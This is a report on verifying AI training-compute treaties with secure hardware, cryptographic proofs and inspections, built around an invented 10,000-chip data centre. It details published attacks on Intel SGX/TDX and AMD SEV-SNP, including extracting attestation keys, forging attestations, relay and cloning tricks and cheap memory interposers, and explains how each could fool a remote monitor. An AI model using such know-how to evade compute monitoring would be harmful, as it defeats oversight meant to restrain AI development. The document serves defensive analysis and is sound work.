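# How secure hardware, deployed cryptography and inspections have held up against determined adversaries

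## The three approaches and what counts as a failure

Verification means checking whether a state keeps a promise it has made to other states. Arms control treaties have depended on it for decades, and researchers now study how it could work for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), such as a limit on the size of the AI systems a state may train. The usual reason for wanting verification, given in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is that a state may refuse to limit itself if it cannot check its rivals, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a disadvantage.

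Proposals for such checks borrow from three fields. Chip makers sell processors that shield a program from the machine's owner and can sign a report of what software they are running. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on ways to prove a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board approved its first inspection rules in 1961, sends inspectors into nuclear plants. All three fields have faced adversaries who wanted to cheat, mostly in settings unrelated to AI.

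The Verifier checks the conduct of the Inspected party. The Inspected party may own the building and the machines, and the staff may be loyal to it.

### A promise about 10,000 chips

Suppose state B declares a data centre of 10,000 AI chips and promises not to carry out any training run above an agreed size, and state A has to check that B keeps this promise. A training run is the long computation in which an AI system learns from data. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra obligations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

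If each chip manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice (an assumption for the example), the whole centre reaches the limit in

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{4}\times 4\times 10^{14}} = 2.5\times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

In a year, the same hall can perform almost thirteen times the permitted amount. With the same chips, B could spend that year on small, lawful runs or break its promise in five weeks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes computational power, the capacity available at a given moment, from compute, the work done over a period. Counting chips measures computational power, but B's promise was about compute.

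A's job is also harder because B has promised not to do something, while signed reports, proofs and site visits all provide evidence that something happened. Baker and colleagues get around this by accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips, much as an auditor accounts for cash. A then needs to know that B's declared computations are genuine and within the rules, that they explain all the work the known chips did, and that B has no other chips hidden.

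### What A learns from a chip

Most of the cryptography in this report is built from four basic tools: encryption, hashes, key pairs and digital signatures. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Keys can also come in pairs, with a private key that the owner guards and a public key that anyone may have. The owner makes a digital signature with the private key, and anyone else can check it with the public key but cannot forge it.

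A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that combines these tools to stop anyone, even the machine's operator, from reading or altering the code and data it protects. The best-documented example is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects one program at a time in what Intel calls an enclave. *SoK: SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, describes remote attestation, the process by which an enclave identifies itself to a distant party. The processor hashes the program as it starts. A special enclave written by Intel puts the hash into a statement and signs it with the attestation key, a private key that Intel's servers issue to the machine. The distant party passes the statement to Intel, which checks the signature. To stop anyone from replaying an old statement, the distant party can send an unpredictable number that the chip must include in what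 it signs. This is one of several methods in *RFC 9334*, a description of attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the Internet Engineering Task Force.

In the invented case, A and B would agree on a monitoring program that counts operations, and every chip would attest to running it. State A could then check on B from home, without seeing B's models or data. But Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and reports a lack of working prototypes.

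To protect users' privacy, signatures in the SGX scheme that van Schaik and colleagues describe can show that a genuine Intel processor signed a statement without revealing which one. That may be enough for a film company or a bank. But A needs 10,000 statements from 10,000 different chips, and with these signatures it could not tell them from 10,000 statements signed by one chip. A treaty would need signatures that identify each chip, and a list of chips to check them against.

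A mainly has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip as described, guarded the keys, and vouches only for genuine devices. A also has to trust that B cannot extract the attestation key from a chip that B owns. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a device may deserve trust on one's own premises but not in someone else's hands. Every chip in the example is in someone else's hands. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) states in its *Summary* of verification mechanisms that today's chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the private key and faking a chip's reported location.

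### What A learns from a proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. B would first publish a commitment, a short fingerprint of a large body of data (such as a model's weights) that keeps B from changing the data later. B would then rewrite its computation as a huge set of equations and prove that it knows numbers that satisfy them all, without showing the numbers.

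It may seem odd that anyone could check this without redoing the work. The trick is random questioning. In the sumcheck protocol, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, count among the building blocks of proofs for neural networks, the prover claims that an enormous sum has a certain value. The Verifier sends a random challenge in each round, and the prover must answer with a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false answer survives a random check only by luck. Over *n* rounds, with numbers drawn from a field of size *p*, the chance of a lie getting through is at most

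$$\frac{n\,d}{p}.$$

With 30 rounds, degree 2 and a field of about 2<sup>256</sup> elements, that is less than one in 2<sup>249</sup>. The security of the complete proof also depends on its other parts, including the commitment, which relies on the well-studied but unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the properties such a system needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can always get a true statement accepted. Soundness, which protects A, means that a false statement passes with only negligible probability, whatever the prover tries. Zero knowledge, which protects B, means that the Verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

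State A doesn't have to trust B's chips or their manufacturer, which is the method's main appeal. But A must still trust the mathematics, the software that checks the proof, and the translation of the treaty's wording into equations. If the equations describe the wrong computation, even a valid proof won't show that B complied with the treaty.

The obstacle is how long the proofs take to produce. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, a light form of further training, takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, so the 29-day run would need some 80 years of proving on the same hardware. The thousandfold figure comes from models of 3 to 13 billion parameters and a method that adjusts only a small add-on to the model. The 80-year estimate is therefore crude, but it would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds before A could use the result. *Crypto x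 AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that full training is even harder to prove because it is long, often randomised, and each step depends on the last. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how well a finished model scores on questions chosen by an auditor. This is useful for other purposes but would not help A much, since a score does not reveal how many operations were used to train the model. A proof about the run that B submits also cannot rule out another run that B keeps secret.

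### What A learns from inspectors

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For states that have placed all their peaceful nuclear activities under inspection, the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sets three objectives, which carry over fairly well to B. Inspectors look for diversion of declared material (chips that leave the hall), undeclared production at declared sites (a forbidden run inside the hall), and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country (a second hall).

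According to MIRI, inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and install cameras. They could start almost immediately with present technology. But inspectors cannot tell what a rack computes by looking at it, so they would also need records of the chips' activity and some way to test those records, such as repeating a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust.

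With inspections, A relies on people, instruments and rights of access. B could try versions of the concealment methods the IAEA lists: falsifying records, replacing real fuel elements with dummies, borrowing material from another plant for the duration of a visit, and obstructing inspectors. The IAEA therefore promises "credible" assurance and states that absolute assurance is impossible.

### Writing the claim down

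"The chips are secure" is not a claim that anyone can test. A usable claim states what the mechanism guarantees, against whom, with what access, and for how long. For the invented case, A might write:

> If B carries out more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations of a single training run on these 10,000 chips, A has at least a 90 percent chance of learning of it within 14 days. This holds for five years against a government that owns the building, employs the staff and can take the chips apart.

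The numbers are made up, but each phrase matters. The claim would be far easier to meet without "can take the chips apart", for example. A comparison shows that none of the three approaches supports the whole claim alone.

| | Guarantee | Against whom | Access the adversary may have | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE with attestation | A chip that reports is running the agreed program | Whoever the maker's threat model names | Control of other software on the machine; physical access only if the threat model covers it | Until someone extracts a key or finds an unrepaired flaw |
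| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated computation on the committed data gave the stated result | Any prover with realistic computing power | Full control of the prover's own machines | As long as the mathematical assumptions hold |
| Inspection | A stated chance of noticing a violation of a stated size | The inspected government | Control of the site, within the access rights that inspectors hold | Between visits, or while monitoring equipment runs |

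A threat model states what an adversary can and cannot do. As van Schaik and colleagues describe it, the SGX threat model assumes that the processor and Intel's own enclaves can be trusted, but the operating system and all other software on the machine cannot. This covers a dishonest administrator at a cloud company quite well. A government with a laboratory and a large supply of spare processors is a different adversary, and a security claim that leaves it out gives A no protection from it. Ansari therefore sorts adversaries into commercial, non-state and nation-state tiers.

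Duration needs the same care. The IAEA bases the timing of its inspections on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. That takes seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. B's equivalent is the 29 days computed above. If inspectors came twice a year, with no monitoring in between, B could complete six runs at the limit between visits.

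### Five kinds of failure

When a mechanism lets a violation through, the cause lies in one of five places, sometimes in several at once.

- Design: the scheme would fail even if everyone built and used it perfectly. If an auditor reveals the test questions before the trainer has committed to a model, the trainer can tune the model to the questions, a trap that Liang and colleagues avoid by having the trainer commit before the questions arrive.
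- Implementation: the plan is good and the product departs from it. Some Intel processors leaked the contents of enclaves, attestation keys included, to other software on the same machine.
- Deployment: a good product runs in bad conditions, for example on a computer whose owner never installed the repair.
- Scope: the violation lay outside what anyone checked, as in Iraq before 1991, where inspectors visited declared sites while the weapons programme went on elsewhere.
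- Enforcement: somebody saw the problem and nothing followed. PowerDVD, a program for playing films on a computer, accepted machines that Intel's attestation service had marked as out of date and affected by a known vulnerability.

The kind of failure determines who can repair it. An engineer can fix a leaking chip but can't help when inspectors don't know that a data centre exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. B's declared centre is right at that limit, and a hidden one half the size might escape notice.

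A scope failure can occur even when a treaty's wording is broad. The IAEA's comprehensive agreements always covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, but the agency concentrated on declared material at declared sites until discoveries in the 1990s forced a change. Similarly, a treaty could let A inspect anywhere on B's territory, and A could still send every inspector to the same hall.

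Enforcement mostly lies outside the mechanism. Baker and colleagues separate it from verification, as the nuclear regime does. The IAEA reports apparent violations, mainly to the United Nations Security Council, and governments decide how to respond. If they do nothing, better detection would not have saved the agreement.

### Lost secrets and accepted lies

A mechanism can fail by accepting a false claim or by leaking information it should have kept private. News reports tend to call either failure a break.

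SGX has suffered both kinds of failure. Van Schaik and colleagues broke its secrecy by extracting a secret seed from the SECRET network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep its users' contracts private, and deriving from it the keys to the private state of every contract. They also built an emulator, software that imitates an enclave with none of the hardware protection, and used extracted attestation keys to make it pass remote attestation. A distant party would have wrongly believed that a genuine, protected processor was at work.

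The emulator is much worse for A than the leak. If B could do the same, A would receive 10,000 reassuring statements a day while the real chips trained whatever B liked. A leak of B's model weights would hurt B, but A might still know just as much about B's conduct. The treaty could survive the leak if B stayed in, but B might leave. Baker and colleagues point out that states have historically insisted on verification methods that do not expose their military secrets, so they may never agree to a mechanism that leaks.

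In a TEE, leaking a secret can also lead to accepting a false claim, because the attestation key is itself a secret and anyone who obtains it can forge attestations. Zero-knowledge proofs separate the two failures more cleanly. Soundness guards against a dishonest prover and zero knowledge against a prying verifier, and one property can fail while the other holds. An inspector can leak a secret by photographing the wrong screen, or accept a false claim by counting dummy chips as real.

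### Three meanings of "broken"

A cryptographer may call a scheme broken once somebody publishes an attack that takes less work than the scheme's claimed level of security implies, even if the attack would take longer than the age of the universe to run. A scheme can be broken in this sense without anyone having been harmed.

Chip makers treat failure as a matter of degree and often as temporary, so a processor can fail and be considered sound again within months. Intel's attestation service can report that a machine is fully trusted, that it needs a different configuration or software changes, or that it needs an update before it can be trusted again. Intel calls the repair TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

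Arms inspectors work with probabilities of detection. For example, the IAEA describes a routine check of fresh reactor fuel that has a 50 percent chance of detecting gross defects. A cryptographer would not accept a proof that missed half of all false claims, but would repeat it until the chance of error was small. Ten checks at 50 percent leave a false claim a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, provided the checks are independent. Random challenges in a proof are independent by construction, but a dummy fuel element good enough to fool an instrument once will probably fool the same instrument again.

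Counts of failures therefore cannot be compared across the three approaches. A published attack on SGX may affect whole families of processors but have no victims outside a laboratory. A weakness in a proof system may be only theoretical. An inspection failure usually involves a single state and is recorded only if someone eventually discovers it. A simple tally would count Iraq's hidden programme as one failure and the published attacks on SGX as many, even though Intel issued updates in response to many of those attacks, while Iraq had years to work before the inspectors learned what they had missed.

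## Testing an enclave's claim against software attacks

Intel promises that SGX protects an enclave from all other software on the machine, including the operating system, the firmware that starts the computer, and the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. For state A, the promise would mean that B could control all the other software on the computer and still be unable to read the monitoring program, alter it or fake its reports. This is a fair promise to test because Intel chose the terms and the attacker doesn't have to open the computer's case.

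### How a distant party comes to trust an enclave

In the scheme that van Schaik and colleagues describe, attestation takes five steps.

1. While loading the enclave, the processor hashes the parts of its code and data that the developer has chosen to measure. It also records a hash of the developer's public key.
2. The enclave runs a special instruction, and the processor issues a local report containing both hashes. The processor authenticates this report with a key that only one other program on the machine can obtain.
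3. That program is Intel's Quoting Enclave. It checks the report and so confirms that the report came from the same processor.
4. The Quoting Enclave puts the hashes into a statement called a quote and signs it with the machine's attestation key. The quote also shows whether the enclave is running in production mode or in debug mode, which lets the operator look inside.
5. The distant party has Intel check the signature and, if it is good, compares the hash with that of the program it expected.

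The distant party relies entirely on the signature in step 4. Anyone who holds the attestation key can write any hash into a quote and sign it without running an enclave. Van Schaik and colleagues built an emulator that passed attestation this way. According to the researchers' website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a commercial server for film decryption keys then accepted the emulator as a genuine enclave and sent them real keys.

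A key taken from one SGX machine can be enough to undermine a whole network, because SGX's privacy-preserving signatures hide which processor signed. An attacker can therefore use that key to sign for an impostor anywhere. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), warns that an attacker with the attestation key of any machine in the world can redirect a connection from the intended provider to a compromised computer.

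A treaty would need chip-specific signatures anyway, so a key taken from chip 17 would let B impersonate only that chip. But a software attack takes little effort to repeat once it is written, and B could probably run it on all 10,000 chips if they shared the flaw.

### Which assumption failed, and who had to fix it

Van Schaik and colleagues sort the published attacks on SGX into five classes.

Some attacks infer secrets from access patterns. SGX hides an enclave's data, but the enclave shares caches and memory with other programs, and the operating system manages its memory in blocks called pages. These attacks break the assumption that an observer who cannot read the data learns nothing important from where and when the program fetches it. If a program takes one path when a secret bit is 1 and another when it is 0, the sequence of pages reveals the bit. Researchers using an attack called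 CopyCat recovered a signing key from a single run by counting the enclave's instructions. The application developer has to fix this by writing code whose path does not depend on secrets, which works for particular cryptographic routines but is much harder for ordinary programs.

Memory corruption is a more familiar attack. It exploits the false assumption that the program inside the enclave has no bugs that let an attacker overwrite its memory. Intel leaves such bugs outside SGX's threat model, so developers are entirely responsible for them. Writing the enclave in a language that prevents these errors, such as Rust, helps.

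To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next, runs them early, and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. Speculative execution attacks exploit the fact that discarded instructions can still change the contents of the cache, contrary to the assumption that they leave no trace. An attacker who manipulates the predictions can use these changes to make an enclave expose its keys. Developers have to compile their programs with barriers that stop the processor from running instructions early, and insist on up-to-date microcode, the low-level instructions that Intel can revise after selling a chip.

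Developers cannot defend against attacks that leak enclave memory directly, so Intel has to repair the processor through microcode. These attacks showed that the processor can fail to keep enclave data separate inside its caches and buffers, contrary to what had been assumed. Several used the operating system's right to move enclave pages in and out of memory, which let attackers reach data they chose even when the enclave was not running. These attacks are the most dangerous for attestation because they can leak the attestation key.

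Finally, an attacker can induce faults or measure power use. Intel had assumed that a processor would compute correctly at any voltage software could select, and that its power readings would reveal nothing useful. Both assumptions were wrong, and Intel disabled the software controls involved.

The researchers' overview assigns 15 of its 29 entries to the developer, 13 to Intel and one to neither. The division isn't clean, because Intel also writes enclaves. The kind of mistake assigned to developers could also expose the attestation key if Intel made it in the Quoting Enclave. In the treaty case, A and B would presumably write the monitoring program together and take on the developer's share of the problems.

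### From Foreshadow to Downfall

Five episodes show how the attacks on SGX developed. SGAxe, in the third row, applied the CacheOut leak to Intel's attestation keys.

| Year | Attack | What the attacker could obtain | Intel's first microcode update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | Any enclave memory held in the cache, including attestation keys | Second quarter of 2018 |
| 2019 | Plundervolt | Encryption keys, worked out from errors that software-controlled voltage changes had caused | Fourth quarter of 2019 |
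| 2020 | CacheOut and SGAxe | Enclave memory, including attestation keys | Second quarter of 2020 |
| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | Much of the enclave's memory, and processor registers | Fourth quarter of 2022 |
| 2023 | Downfall | Registers that encryption code commonly uses | Third quarter of 2023 |

The history of individual processor families does not suggest that this sequence of attacks was just a new product losing its early faults. Intel's Rocket Lake processors, from 2021, were unaffected by Foreshadow, CacheOut, Plundervolt and four other attacks in the survey that had required microcode repairs on older models. But by the end of 2023, three further attacks had required repairs to Rocket Lake, and one of them, ÆPIC Leak, did not affect most of the older families.

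Skylake, the oldest processor family in the comparison, was no longer supported when Downfall appeared, and the survey lists no update for it. If A's claim has to hold for five years, A should check that the manufacturer will support the processor for that long.

### Confidential virtual machines

Confidential virtual machines protect a whole virtual computer, so customers can move existing software into them with little rewriting. AMD's current version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's version is TDX. Both companies promise protection from a hostile hypervisor and hostile startup firmware.

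Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, broke AMD's promise using only software. AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric. A security coprocessor, which runs only AMD's firmware, sets up a table in memory that determines who may change each page. The researchers altered the startup firmware to leave part of the network's routing unlocked. The hypervisor could then divert the coprocessor's writes, so the table kept values the attacker had chosen. AMD had assumed the routing would be fixed by this stage, and the coprocessor's firmware did not check. The attack also depended on a second fault, in which the coprocessor's writes to memory followed the routing rules for devices before those for memory.

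The researchers could then forge attestations without stealing a key. The coprocessor measures a virtual machine once, when it starts, and stores the result in a protected page. They replaced the measurement of an altered machine with that of an approved one, and the coprocessor signed the false value. A list of individual chips would not protect A against this attack, because the signature comes from a chip on the list.

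They also switched a virtual machine to debug mode after it had passed attestation, which gave the hypervisor access to all its memory. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success. Over 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and about 1.6 milliseconds, and the victim could not detect the failed attempts.

The paper reports that forging an attestation works "with 100% probability". The researchers got this figure on their own server, which had an AMD Zen 5 processor, and assumed an attacker who controls both the firmware and the hypervisor. They did not test the attack on a cloud provider's machines or on earlier processor generations. They told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD's advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, attributes it to a missing lock check and rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10.

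This score counts no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues gained read access to protected memory. Scores are also lower when an attacker needs administrator rights. That makes sense for a company worried about outsiders, but B would have those rights from the first day.

Some of the same researchers, and others, soon found more flaws. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the coprocessor use its high privileges on the hypervisor's behalf. They forged attestations on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, and their attacks took 1 to 25 milliseconds. They argue that the two attacks reveal a systemic weakness in AMD's internal network, so repairing each flaw separately may not be enough. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) interfered with a protected machine from another thread on the same processor core. AMD rates that flaw low to medium and announces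 mitigations in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

An attack like Fabricked may or may not be possible on Intel hardware. Schlüter and colleagues looked for one but gave up because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. They note that an earlier Google review of TDX considered hostile startup firmware and found no weakness, but the reviewers also complained about missing specifications and source code.

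Google did find a serious flaw elsewhere in TDX. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reported one vulnerability that let a hypervisor fully compromise a protected machine and four that could leak confidential memory from Intel's own TDX software. The worst one involved live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another computer. Intel's software checked the incoming machine's settings and used them a moment later. In between, the host could change the machine from "migratable" to "debug" and gain access to its entire decrypted state, according to a post by Google's researchers quoted in SecurityWeek. Intel (2026) rated the flaw 8.4 out of 10 for severity and released updates.

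The failed assumption was that the settings would not change between being checked and being used. Programmers have known about this kind of error for decades, and researchers had already examined TDX unusually closely. Google Project Zero's *Technical Report into Intel TDX* (2023) described ten confirmed vulnerabilities in pre-release code. Microsoft's researchers then spent four months on version 1.5, focusing on live migration and two other new features, in a joint review published by Intel. The production software still contained a flaw that allowed complete compromise when Google examined it in 2025. Swidowski and colleagues count 34,862 lines of code added since version 1.0. Live migration is useful to cloud companies, but A has no obvious need for it and could ask for a version without it.

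### Genuine evidence that misleads

An accurate attestation can still mislead A if it describes a different machine from the one A is connected to. Attested TLS is meant to prevent this by combining TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, with evidence from a TEE.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's version and a draft internet standard. Both replace the certificate that usually identifies a server with attestation evidence. The client learns what software is running but not whose machine is running it, so an attacker may be able to divert the connection to a different server.

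A relay attack exploits the link between the evidence and the connection. The attacker opens one connection to a genuine enclave and another to the victim, and passes the enclave's evidence from the first to the second. The Verifier's unpredictable number does not prevent this, because the evidence is new. State A could receive a valid attestation from the right chip and then take its daily logs from another of B's computers. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Sardar's team tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection and none prevented relay attacks. The affected systems include one that Meta built for WhatsApp.

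Specialists disagree about how far the problem reaches. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they host, distinguishes weak designs, which bind only the unpredictable number, from robust ones, which also bind data such as the server's certificate. It argues that a relay attack succeeds against a robust design only if a private key leaks from the protected environment. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from Anjuna, a company that sells confidential computing software, says the researchers broke a protocol construction rather than the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is a fair correction to headlines about a broken core, but it also means that A cannot judge a mechanism by its chip alone, because a weak protocol would let B deceive A even if the processor were sound.

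Attestation shows that an approved program is running, but it does not by itself show that only one copy is running. In a cloning attack, the operator exploits this by starting several copies of an enclave and dividing the inputs among them. *No Forking Way* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2023) examined 72 SGX applications and found about a fifth of them vulnerable to cloning. In B's data centre, one copy of the monitoring program could log the permitted work for A while another handled the rest. The developers would have to design the program so that A could detect a second copy.

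### What the defence can claim

Vendors can reasonably reply that they repair flaws. Van Schaik and colleagues list twelve attacks that called for a repair from Intel, and Intel issued microcode against ten of them. The other two, one of which uses external hardware, fall outside SGX's threat model. Cloud companies can also act quickly for their customers. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* state that Google has already applied the mitigation for Fabricked and that customers don't need to do anything. Some repairs can also be verified remotely. AMD says that a protected machine can confirm through attestation that the fix for an earlier flaw in AMD's microcode loading is active, so the machine's owner can refuse to use an unrepaired host.

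Many of the attacks also required full control of the host. For a bank that rents machines from a reputable cloud company, this rules out most outsiders and leaves a fairly small number of employees. It doesn't help A, because B controls the host, which is the situation the vendors promised to protect against.

Evidence of exploitation outside laboratories is scarce. Swidowski and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the TDX flaws against Google's customers. How much this should reassure A depends on how likely an attack would have been to come to light. Suppose A began with a 30 percent suspicion that somebody had exploited a certain flaw, and suppose that victims or investigators would notice only one such attack in twenty. After hearing of no attack, A's suspicion should fall to

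$$\frac{0.30\times 0.95}{0.30\times 0.95+0.70}\approx 0.29.$$

If they would notice nine attacks in ten, the same silence would reduce it to about 4 percent.

The first case seems closer to the truth for TEEs. The victims of Fabricked could not see the failed attempts, and Giersfeld and colleagues describe their attacks as not easily detectable. SGX.Fail concedes that nobody can know for certain whether others had already used its attack on the SECRET network. Motives also differ, since a cloud company that robbed its customers would risk its whole business, while B might gain a strategic advantage by cheating. The scarcity of known attacks is therefore decent evidence that commercial operators have mostly behaved, but poor evidence about what B could do.

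### Questions to put to a vendor

Before relying on a TEE, A could ask its vendor for written answers to these questions.

- Does the promise hold if the operator replaces the startup firmware as well as the hypervisor, and who has tried this on production hardware? AMD's threat model covered the case on paper.
- Which attacks does the threat model exclude, and which does the vendor leave to the author of the protected program?
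- How much code has to work correctly, and who outside the company has read it? Google's 2025 review of TDX could not include one important startup check, because Intel's source code for it was unavailable.
- What can the operator change after a machine has passed attestation? Fabricked and the TDX migration flaw both gave the attacker a debug mode that the owner had not approved.
- Does each attestation identify one chip, and what ties it to the connection that carries it? A formal proof of the protocol is worth asking for here.
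- Can the Verifier detect a second copy of the same program?
- Can the Verifier reject a chip that lacks the latest repair, and can the operator reinstall the old firmware later?
- If somebody forged an attestation, what trace would remain, and could anyone other than the operator see it?
- What should the Verifier conclude when a chip stops reporting? Intel does not promise that a TDX machine will keep running, since the host can always deny it resources. A treaty would need its own rule for silence, or B could simply switch the monitoring off and blame a fault.

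## Testing tamper resistance when the adversary holds the device

State B owns the hall and everything in it, so besides replacing software, it can open a server, fit extra parts, or send a processor to a laboratory. Tamper resistance is a device's ability to keep its secrets and work correctly despite such physical attacks. Makers of server chips, game consoles and bank equipment have aimed for very different levels of it.

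### What server chips gave up

A TEE is most exposed where its data leaves the processor for the memory modules, because anyone who opens the machine can reach that connection. Three guarantees matter there: confidentiality (an onlooker cannot read the data), integrity (the processor detects altered data), and freshness (the processor detects data that has been replaced with an older version).

The original SGX offered all three. For each small block of memory, the processor kept a counter that went up with every write and a short check code that would no longer match if the data changed. It arranged the counters in a tree and stored the top of the tree inside the chip. The processor would reject an old block because it would not match the current counters.

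Intel had designed this for small amounts of memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes the later change as a way to go from 512 megabytes of protected memory to 1 terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021). An increase of that size would therefore take four more levels, and the processor might have to fetch data from each of them whenever it read a block. The tree itself would also take up a lot of memory.

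Intel removed the integrity tree from its server chips and added other checks to stop software from exploiting the tree's absence. However, the paper's own comparison lists the new design as having no integrity or freshness protection against hardware attacks.

Keeping the check codes without the tree would not have been enough. *SecScale* (2024) points out that an attacker can restore an old value together with its old code, and the two will still match.

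The change also weakened confidentiality. In the original design, the counter affected the encryption, so the same data looked different each time the processor wrote it. *SecDDR* (2022) explains that newer products saved storage and memory traffic by dropping these counters. Their encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address, under the same key, always produces the same encrypted text.

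Suppose A's monitoring program keeps writing "yes" or "no" to one place in memory. An onlooker sees two scrambled values alternating and, after learning what one of them means, can read all the rest. Intel (2026) describes the risk as an attacker building a dictionary. Programmers can add random values to the data, but Intel says that adding them once only makes the dictionary larger. Changing them at every write protects the data better but takes more storage.

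### Four attacks in twelve months

Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small board placed between a processor and its memory.

| Attack | Guarantee defeated | Systems affected | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Confidentiality | SGX on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Mainly integrity | SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 |
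| TEE.fail (2025) | Confidentiality | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | Freshness, and through it integrity | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts |

WireTap and Battering RAM exploit the same weakness. WireTap only observes memory traffic, but its researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they had extracted attestation keys and could pass off unprotected code as genuine SGX. Battering RAM actively redirects memory traffic, which Intel says lets an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, it evades the defences chip makers added after an earlier attack by the same team.

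TEE.fail extended the listening attack to current servers. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature to recover an Intel key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's service rated it as completely trusted. Both SGX and TDX depend on this key, so the researchers could sign any statement about either. The signing code was written to resist timing attacks, but that did not help because this attack matched encrypted values instead.

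AMD introduced a feature that hides a virtual machine's encrypted data from the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues still extracted signing keys from a protected machine, because the feature does not hide the data from someone with physical access to the wires that carry it.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is the most worrying of the four for A. The researchers dropped selected writes to memory, so the processor kept using old data as though it were new. On TDX, they started their own virtual machine, replaced the record of what it had loaded with the record of an approved program, and requested an attestation. Intel's software signed the false record. As with Fabricked, a list of genuine chips would not have exposed the substitution.

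Some Intel processors have an optional mode that adds integrity codes, which Intel recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode only partly limits DDRop. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the DDRop team read another customer's memory only in the default mode. But De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker can forge the attestation of their own virtual machine in both modes. B would be this kind of attacker, since it would be lying about a machine it runs itself.

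A machine with a freshness check can still be vulnerable. Some laptops have a memory chip with a counter that can only go up, which is meant to stop a thief from restoring an old state to get more guesses at a PIN. *Hello Again* (2026) found that one manufacturer's chips leaked the secret key that protects the counter. It also found a flaw in the way AMD used such chips, which allowed an attack even if the chip was sound.

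### The falling price

For years, defenders of TEEs could argue that physical attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. Chuang and colleagues trace a cost estimate of about $170,000 to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, a 2020 paper by Lee, Jung and colleagues. That attack relied on seeing which memory addresses an enclave used, which even the original SGX design left unencrypted.

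The four interposers do different things, and Battering RAM was already cheaper in 2025 than DDRop was a year later, so the figures don't form a consistent series of prices for one attack. The $159 figure excludes labour, research and development, and is based on building ten sets. Still, the team has published its designs, so the next user would not have to repeat most of the research.

If eight AI chips share each server, B has 1,250 servers. Parts for one DDRop device in each server would cost about $200,000 in total, a trivial sum for a government and a small one for many companies. Installation takes minutes. After that, an attacker who controls the server's software can carry out the rest of the attack through software.

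### How a lie about one chip spread to another

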